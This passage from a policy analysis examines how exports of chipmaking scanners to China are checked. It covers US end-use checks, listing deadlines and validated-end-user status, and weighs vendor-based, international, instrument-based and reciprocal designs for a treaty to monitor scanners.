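BIS guidelines, as GAO described them, require the officer to inspect either the goods or the records of what happened to them. The officer also has to confirm that equipment is at the address on the licence and is being used as the licence allows. Some licences for chipmaking equipment forbid making chips with features below a certain size, and an officer could not confirm compliance with that limit just by looking at the machine.

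### Permission from China's commerce ministry

A US officer cannot arrange a visit directly with a Chinese fab. Before 2004, the Chinese government limited how many checks it would allow and what they could cover. That year the two countries signed an understanding that set rules for the visits and allowed more of them. The understanding relies on End-User Statements, documents from China's commerce ministry about who will use the goods and how. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* says that applicants for some US licences must ask the Chinese importer to obtain one.

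In October 2007, the ministry announced that Chinese organisations could not host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) contains a similar ban. A company must report any foreign request for a visit immediately, and must not agree to it before the ministry consents. The fine for a violation is up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), or up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases. A large chipmaker could easily afford either fine, but in the worst cases the ministry can also order a company to suspend operations.

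*China's Reporting Regime for Strategic-Mineral Export Control Violations* (Hamamoto 2026) describes a Chinese notice, in effect since 1 July, that invites anyone to report a company that accepts a foreign inspection without permission. The notice covers only strategic minerals, so it does not apply to fabs' scanners, but it suggests that the ministry is becoming stricter about foreign inspections.

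### The Unverified List and the 60-day deadlines

When BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that require no licence. The Entity List is much harsher, because suppliers need a licence to send a listed company most or all American goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

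Until October 2022, a government could delay a check without much risk that its companies would be put on the Entity List, which is harsher than the Unverified List. Under a policy set that month, BIS would put a company on the Unverified List if its government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, according to the trade newsletter WTTL (2022). After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) made a government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for adding a company to the Entity List, so a company could lose its American suppliers because of its government's conduct.

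The same rule added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC, and removed nine. That December, BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, although the official reason was the risk that it would pass goods to listed companies such as Huawei. BIS also removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after checking them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. LexBlog reports that the first companies added to the Entity List under the new policy were nine in Russia, whose government had not cooperated.

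### How many checks there are

The best figures for China come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). They cover post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together. US fiscal years begin in October.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports per check |
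|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

The last column understates coverage because it appears to count all exports, including many that nobody would need to check. The number of checks nearly quadrupled in the year after BIS introduced its deadlines, which suggests that the threat behind them worked. But China also lifted its Covid travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

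Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) gives a lower figure for the 15 months after October 2022. It counts completed checks, and Hong Kong may account for much of the difference.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not published the number of end-use checks it completed in China in 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives a worldwide total of 1,840 checks in 73 countries that fiscal year. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them. Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) puts the number of these officers in 2025 at only 11, while Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12. Each officer made about 135 to 150 checks, or nearly three a week, alongside other duties. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) cites an advocacy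 group's claim, based on earlier reports, that BIS had just two inspection officers for all of China.

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress in July for enough money to increase BIS's overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65. The 25 may include staff who are not inspectors, so BIS has not necessarily doubled its inspectors since 2025.

Nobody outside the government knows how many of the checks concerned chipmaking tools. GAO found that BIS approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, and that 903 of them required a check. GAO was not allowed to publish how many checks took place. The Commerce Department argued that violators could use the number to learn where the department was looking. The June 2026 audit lists the kinds of goods that BIS failed to check, but those entries are blacked out in the public version.

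BIS also seems to publish no figure for how long it waits for a visit in China. According to the audit, 99 of the 642 checks approved over the five years were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and specialists had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Officers had made most of those 76 visits and the paperwork was unfinished in Washington, so China was not necessarily to blame.

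### Validated end users

In 2007 BIS began offering some fabs in China "validated end user" status, the licence waiver that Samsung and SK Hynix later held. In return, a fab agreed to keep records, use the goods only at named sites for civilian work, and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

A committee from several US departments examined each applicant's ownership, past compliance, customers and intelligence record. The committee had to approve an applicant unanimously but could withdraw approval by majority vote. BIS planned to review each approved company's records every six months, and the committee could order a visit if something looked wrong.

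Officials could in theory have learned more about production from the programme than from an ordinary check. BIS could limit the kinds of chip a fab made with the equipment. GAO gives the example of a fab with a system for tracking customer orders, which officials could use to check its customer list during a visit. A scanner inspector would want similar records, because knowing the customers and their orders could help distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

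But BIS launched the programme before agreeing with China on how the visits would work. China's commerce ministry wanted the visits to follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement, and asked BIS to approve no more companies until this was settled. In March 2008 the US export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the visits. The two sides were still negotiating when GAO reported that September, and BIS had agreed to postpone the one visit it had requested.

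### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC after the 2025 revocation

The most important users of the programme were foreign companies with fabs in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September, removed from it Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and a former Intel fab in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. The bureau expected the change to produce an extra 1,000 licence applications a year. It took effect on 31 December, the same day that TSMC's fab in Nanjing lost the same privilege.

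BIS replaced the status with annual licences. Two people familiar with the decision said Samsung and SK Hynix had received approval to bring in equipment during 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said its Nanjing fab had also received an annual licence, as reported in Particle.news' *U.S. Issues 2026 Chip-Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC*.

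| | Validated end user, until 31 December 2025 | Annual licence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No fixed end date, but BIS could withdraw it | One calendar year |
| What the fab could receive | Any item on its approved list | Equipment and parts in a plan approved for the year |
| Expansion and upgrades | Depended on the approved items and conditions | Not allowed, according to Korean press reports |
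| On-site reviews | The company had to agree to them | Not mentioned in public accounts |

The licences are not public, so the right-hand column relies on press reports and BIS's brief description. BIS says only that it now controls the capacity and technology level of these fabs. TrendForce reports that the companies may struggle to predict a year ahead which machines and spare parts they will need.

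That yearly plan could help inspectors. As in the declarations a treaty body would want, a fab has to list the equipment it expects, and officials can compare the list with what arrives. The companies also have a strong reason to be accurate, since a missing part could stop a production line. But the plan covers goods under US control, so a fab's existing Dutch scanners would appear in it only indirectly, through American spare parts.

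### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Netherlands and Japan license most of the important scanners, but they say much less than the United States about what happens after delivery. EU rules normally require an end-use statement for an individual export licence, and Japan also asks buyers for written undertakings. Neither government publishes the conditions on individual scanner licences. There seems to be no public record of Dutch or Japanese officials visiting Chinese fabs to count scanners.

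An unpublished arrangement for end-use checks could exist. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States reportedly agreed informally in January 2023 to restrict some lithography tools, according to the American Enterprise Institute, but they have not released the details. Any monitoring might also depend on ASML's engineers, who already see the machines.

Some Japanese machine tools contain a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it, and the owner must then ask the maker to unlock it. Manufacturers adopted these sensors largely because of export controls. A similar device on a scanner could report a move without stopping the machine, which would avoid some of the objections to remote shutdown.

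### How useful this access would be for tracking scanners

The number of visits would not be the main obstacle. If China's 343 immersion scanners were in 34 fabs, as in the earlier example, visiting every fab four times a year would take 136 visits. BIS approved 174 checks for China and Hong Kong in 2024. A scanner inspection would take longer than one of those checks, because the inspector would have to read every machine's serial number, but a few dozen inspectors could probably make all the visits.

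Advance notice is a much bigger problem. Under the 2022 policy, a government can delay a check for 60 days before BIS lists the company, and for 120 days before BIS moves the company to the harsher list. By the earlier estimates, moving an immersion scanner takes 6 to 12 weeks. A fab that had sent one to a secret site could therefore bring it back before the visit, possibly within the first 60 days.

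An end-use check also covers only a particular export, and the officer has no general right to count the other machines in the building or open a locked hall. If a fab had 20 scanners and BIS had licensed one etching machine, the officer could confirm that the etching machine was there and leave without learning that a scanner was missing. A treaty inspector would need the right to see every place where a scanner could operate and to make IAEA-style surprise visits to some of them.

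The threat of listing is also weakest at the fabs that matter most. SMIC and YMTC are already on the Entity List, so they have less to lose if China blocks a visit. BIS says the Biden administration approved more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS approved only 16, and only for unusual cases. Refusing licences keeps new equipment out but leaves fewer new shipments to inspect, so BIS has fewer reasons to request visits.

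It is hard to tell how much diversion the checks miss. BIS has not published the ratings for China. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so about one in five did not confirm that the buyer was complying. Specialists chose those shipments because they looked risky, so the share for ordinary fabs might be much lower.

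In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials over illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS does not say that an end-use check uncovered the case. A check could have missed it, because an officer who visits the declared buyer of one shipment may learn nothing about a shipment that went elsewhere.

Some failures arose within BIS rather than in China. BIS learned of the 99 open cases only through the audit, because its computer system did not alert anyone when a check was overdue. Specialists also failed to open investigations in five cases and to put companies on an internal watch list in 13. The 23 checks that never happened covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, so none could have been a new immersion scanner. Even so, a treaty body that lost track of its visits could overlook a missing scanner for a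 year. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

### China's objections and its own checks abroad

China does not reject end-use checks in principle, but its main stated condition is that foreign officials must not inspect Chinese companies without the government's consent. The 2024 regulation gives China's own commerce ministry similar powers over foreign buyers of Chinese goods, and the ministry can verify an end user on site before granting a licence. Buyers must promise not to change the use of the goods or pass them on without permission. Those who don't cooperate with a check can be put on a watchlist similar to the US Unverified List, and Chinese exporters must then submit a risk assessment before selling to them.

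The regulation also says China will cooperate with other countries under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". China could reasonably object to a scanner agreement that sent American officials into SMIC but no Chinese ones into Intel. A treaty could meet that objection by using international inspectors and opening fabs in both countries on the same terms. It would also have to replace the ministry's case-by-case approval with a standing right of access, or the ministry could delay any visit that might expose cheating.

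China already accepts international inspections in its chemical industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make routine visits to commercial chemical plants in China and the United States. The government usually gets between 48 and 120 hours' notice, depending on the chemicals involved, which would be too little time to bring back a missing scanner.

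## Whether tool vendors can serve as treaty monitors

A scanner inspector would need to know which modules matter, how to read a pulse counter and how to judge whether a reported fault is plausible. Most people with this expertise work for the companies that make the machines. A treaty could give much of the monitoring to ASML, Nikon and the laser makers if the countries involved trusted them.

### What vendors could offer

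ASML already has delivery records, regular access to its customers' fabs and around 10,000 support staff. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of 33 arms control treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Fabs also have a reason to let in ASML's engineers, who repair their machines, whereas inspectors have no similar service to offer.

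A new inspectorate would struggle to hire people as good as the vendors' engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. If a recruit needed two years to learn EUV and immersion scanners, the same limit would leave five years of useful work. The obvious recruits would be former ASML engineers, some of whom would own ASML shares or hope to return to the company. The treaty body could make them sell the shares and bar them from returning for a few years, but both rules would put off some applicants.

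### Why neither side would fully trust them

ASML expects China to provide around 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or about €8.9 billion. Quell reports that the company made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. At that margin, Chinese customers would bring in about €3.8 billion of profit a year, and ASML would risk losing some of it whenever it reported one of those customers.

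In purely financial terms, a vendor gains by hiding a missing scanner if:

R > p × F

A vendor that finds a customer violating the treaty has a financial reason to report it only if pF exceeds R, where R is the profit the vendor would lose by reporting, p is the chance that someone else exposes a cover-up, and F is what exposure would cost the vendor. Suppose the customer accounts for a quarter of ASML's Chinese sales and would stop buying for a year, so that R is about €0.95 billion. F must then exceed €9.5 billion if p is 10 percent, but only €1.9 billion if p is 50 percent. Independent checks on the vendor would raise p and so reduce the need for enormous fines.

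F could be very large, because Washington could cut ASML off from Cymer's lasers and other American technology. R could also be smaller than it looks, since ASML might sell the cancelled machines to someone else. A deliberate cover-up therefore seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine ASML not looking very hard for violations. The Canadian bank TD left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored, despite banks' legal duty to report suspicious customers. In 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

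The Dutch government has a similar conflict of interest, because it both licenses ASML's exports and defends the company's business. In written answers to a member of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026), trade minister Sjoerdsma warned that broad measures like the MATCH Act could reduce chip-equipment makers' revenue and weaken their market position. In June he went to Washington to lobby against the bill. Japan would face the same conflict over Nikon and Canon, which CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists with ASML among the bill's main targets.

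China, by contrast, complains that the Dutch government gives in to Washington. In 2019 The Hague blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China under heavy American pressure, according to IO+. When the Dutch extended their licensing rules to more immersion scanners in 2024, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries into tightening their controls, the South China Morning Post reported. An article in the state-run Global Times, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), quotes a Chinese analyst who says ASML has to respond to American demands while trying to expand in China.

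State media are better evidence of the official line than of fab managers' views, and those managers have kept buying from ASML. But a fab that buys from ASML might still not accept it as an informant. Spying allegations in a Dutch book about the company made that acceptance less likely in November 2025. DIGITIMES's *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* treats the allegations as a test of whether a chip company can stay neutral. ASML called statements in the book highly inaccurate and denied knowingly breaking an agreement with any government. A Chinese official could still cite the book as a reason to keep ASML out of a treaty, even without believing it.

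The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner showed that Washington doesn't treat ASML as neutral either. The company's findings would not help a treaty if neither government accepted them, even though distrust from both might mean that it is fairly independent.

### Four possible designs

Suppose an ASML engineer goes to a Chinese fab to service an immersion scanner and finds an empty bay. The fab says it sold the machine last month. The table compares four ways a treaty could handle this.

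| Design | Who could lie | Who would notice | What secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor reports to its own government | The vendor, to protect sales, or the government, to protect the vendor | Perhaps another country's intelligence agency | The fab's capacity, to a government that controls its supplies |
| The vendor reports to an international body | The vendor, or a fab that puts pressure on the engineer | The body, if the state's declaration or a joint visit contradicts the report | The fab's capacity, to the body's staff |
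| An inspectorate checks with its own instruments | The fab, by tampering with an instrument | The body, from broken seals or a mismatch with the vendor's data | How heavily the fab uses each scanner |
| Each side's experts visit the other's fabs | The hosts, by hiding a hall, or the visitors, by inventing a violation | Only the other side, unless a neutral observer comes too | Possibly the fab's manufacturing methods |

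### Reports to the vendor's own government

The Netherlands could adopt the simplest form of vendor monitoring without a treaty, by making reports a condition of ASML's export licences. An engineer who found an empty bay where a machine should be would tell ASML, and ASML would tell the trade ministry.

Other governments would then have to guess what the ministry did with the report. Sjoerdsma told parliament in July that Dutch authorities make enforcement decisions themselves, under Dutch law and on the basis of objective facts. He would not say what export-control information the government shares with other countries. If the ministry accepted the fab's explanation, US officials might suspect the ministry of protecting ASML. If it passed the report to the United States, China could accuse ASML of spying, and the engineer could face prosecution.

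The ministry's response could also put ASML in legal trouble. Under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company risks severe penalties if it drops a contract to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If The Hague ordered ASML to stop servicing the fab, the company might have to break either Dutch or Chinese law.

This design also gives foreign governments no information about Chinese-made scanners. Shanghai Aishengna would report a missing machine to Beijing, and neither would have to tell anyone else.

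### Reports to an international body

If the engineer's report went to a treaty body, the body's staff could ask the fab for the sale contract and check whether the buyer had declared the scanner. They would tell member states about any mismatch they could not resolve, so no single government could suppress it. ASML would file the same reports on Intel, Samsung and TSMC, so the company would look less like one side's agent.

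The OPCW works in a somewhat similar way. Chemical companies declare their activities to their own governments, which pass the declarations on to the OPCW, and its inspectors check the declarations by visiting a selection of plants. The chemical industry helped negotiate the rules, including limits on what inspectors can see. Chipmakers would probably accept a scanner treaty more readily if they also helped negotiate it.

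The chemical convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments don't invoke such rights against a violator with a great-power patron. The researchers favor automatic triggers instead. In a scanner treaty, for example, a mismatch left unexplained for seven days could lead to a visit. This would also help ASML, because the customer could blame the rule rather than ASML for the visit.

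Access to confidential records would have to be limited. ASML says that a handful of its employees in Silicon Valley stole software for optimising masks, planning to build a rival product and sell it to one of ASML's customers in South Korea. ASML uncovered the theft and won $223 million in damages. A treaty body's staff could also steal a fab's data, and the body would probably find it harder to sue them than ASML did to sue over its theft.

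The body should also employ its staff directly instead of borrowing them from vendors or governments. Many UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s were on loan from governments, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. The UN's next inspection body for Iraq hired its own staff.

But this design still depends on vendors telling the truth and having engineers in the fab. The MATCH Act could end the engineers' presence in much of China.

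### An inspectorate with its own instruments

In the third design, the treaty body would attach its own seals and sealed recorders to the scanner. These would raise an alarm the day the fab disconnected the machine, and the ASML engineer's report would be a second source. Monitoring would continue even if the fab kept ASML's engineers out or ASML left China.

Inspectors can sometimes rely on instruments they don't fully own. The IAEA already uses the operator's scales at the Georges Besse II enrichment plant, and at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant it shares a laboratory with the Japanese inspectorate. For a scanner, inspectors could take the signal from the laser's pulse counter before it reaches the fab's computers, then compare it with a reading from their own light detector.

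Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that treaties with institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which states inspect each other. This suggests that international bodies usually run the instruments, but it doesn't show that the instruments worked better under them.

Fabs would want to check that the recorders contained no hidden hardware. The treaty body could deliver two supposedly identical recorders for each scanner and let the fab choose one to install and one to take apart. If one recorder in a pair had a hidden transmitter, the fab would have a 50 percent chance of dismantling that one. If ten pairs each contained one altered recorder, the chance of the fab missing all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Monitoring China's 343 immersion scanners this way would take 686 recorders, which should be cheap compared with the scanners.

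ASML would still have to approve the recorder's materials and explain how its lasers behave, so it would know better than most how to fool the device. Inspectors should therefore calibrate the instruments themselves and use ASML's data to check them. This seems the best of the four designs, because it uses the vendor's knowledge without giving the vendor final authority.

It would also take the longest to build. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A scanner treaty could likewise start with vendors reporting new deliveries to an international body and add instruments once inspectors had tested them.

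### Experts from each side

American and Chinese experts could also inspect each other's fabs. The best-known precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company.

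This method, called portal monitoring, revealed little about how the factories made missiles, because the inspectors watched the exits and stayed out of the workshops. It still caused disputes. Votkinsk also made a permitted missile that looked like the SS-20 from the outside, and in 1990 the two sides argued over how the Americans could use an X-ray machine to tell the two types apart. Three missiles left the factory unscanned before the two sides resolved the dispute.

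Baker finds no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its successors. This record is encouraging, but there were few known attempts at serious cheating, so the systems were not severely tested.

Since 1991, a joint agency has sent Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, while the IAEA carries out its own safeguards. The inspectors' expertise makes them harder to fool. In a fab, inspectors with similar expertise in chipmaking would also be better spies, because a process engineer could learn a lot from the order of the machines or the settings on a screen.

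*Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026) describes China's efforts to obtain technology from Dutch strategic industries through cyber espionage, legal pressure and the recruitment of skilled people. TSMC or Intel would cite such findings if a treaty proposed sending Chinese chip engineers into their fabs, and SMIC would have similar worries about American engineers. Government measurement specialists with no experience running a fab would pose less risk, but they would also be less likely to spot a convincing dummy.

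The number of countries is another obstacle. If six participants (the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) each had to inspect the other five, they would need 30 separate arrangements. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues use, states inspect each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases, whereas 47 percent of multilateral cases use institutional inspectors. Experts from each side would probably be most useful as observers on a few visits by an international team.

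### What equal treatment would require

Under a reciprocal treaty, inspectors would have to check every capable scanner on the same terms, wherever it was. By the earlier estimates, about 960 to 1,460 EUV and immersion scanners are outside China and about 340 are inside it, so 74 to 81 percent of the machines to be inspected would be in other countries. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel would bear much of the burden, although the public debate is mostly about China.

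China would have good reason to insist that monitoring cover fabs in other countries too. It has no EUV scanners, so a system that covered only its own fabs would miss the machines best able to make AI chips. It would also want a promise that vendors could keep servicing the scanners they monitored.

Chinese-made scanners should be subject to the same rules as ASML's. The treaty should cover all EUV and immersion machines, because a limit based on overlay could leave out an early Chinese scanner that was later upgraded to be much more accurate. Zhang quotes a Chinese industry official who expects domestic lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Inspections would be easier to agree on before then, while Chinese factories still make only a few machines a year.

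Portal monitoring would suit those factories, and ASML's and Nikon's too. Scanners leave in many crates, along with ordinary spare parts, so inspectors would need to check every crate big enough to hold a projection lens or main frame. ASML plans to make about 195 EUV and immersion scanners in 2026, or nearly four a week, so inspectors would probably need a permanent team at its main site in Veldhoven. Shanghai Aishengna plans to make five, or about one every ten weeks, so inspectors could use cameras at its exits and visit for each shipment. The same rules would apply at both companies, with different numbers of inspectors.

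Taiwan would need a special legal arrangement, because China would object to it joining as a state and Taiwan would object to mainland inspectors at TSMC. The IAEA has a precedent for this. It still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under older agreements that also involve the United States, even though Taiwan lost its membership in the early 1970s. A scanner treaty could use a similar arrangement and let each participant reject inspectors of particular nationalities, but not so many that inspections stopped.

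The United States would have to give up some exceptions it has claimed before. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. If Washington reserved the right to turn inspectors away from Intel's fabs, China would almost certainly do the same for SMIC's.
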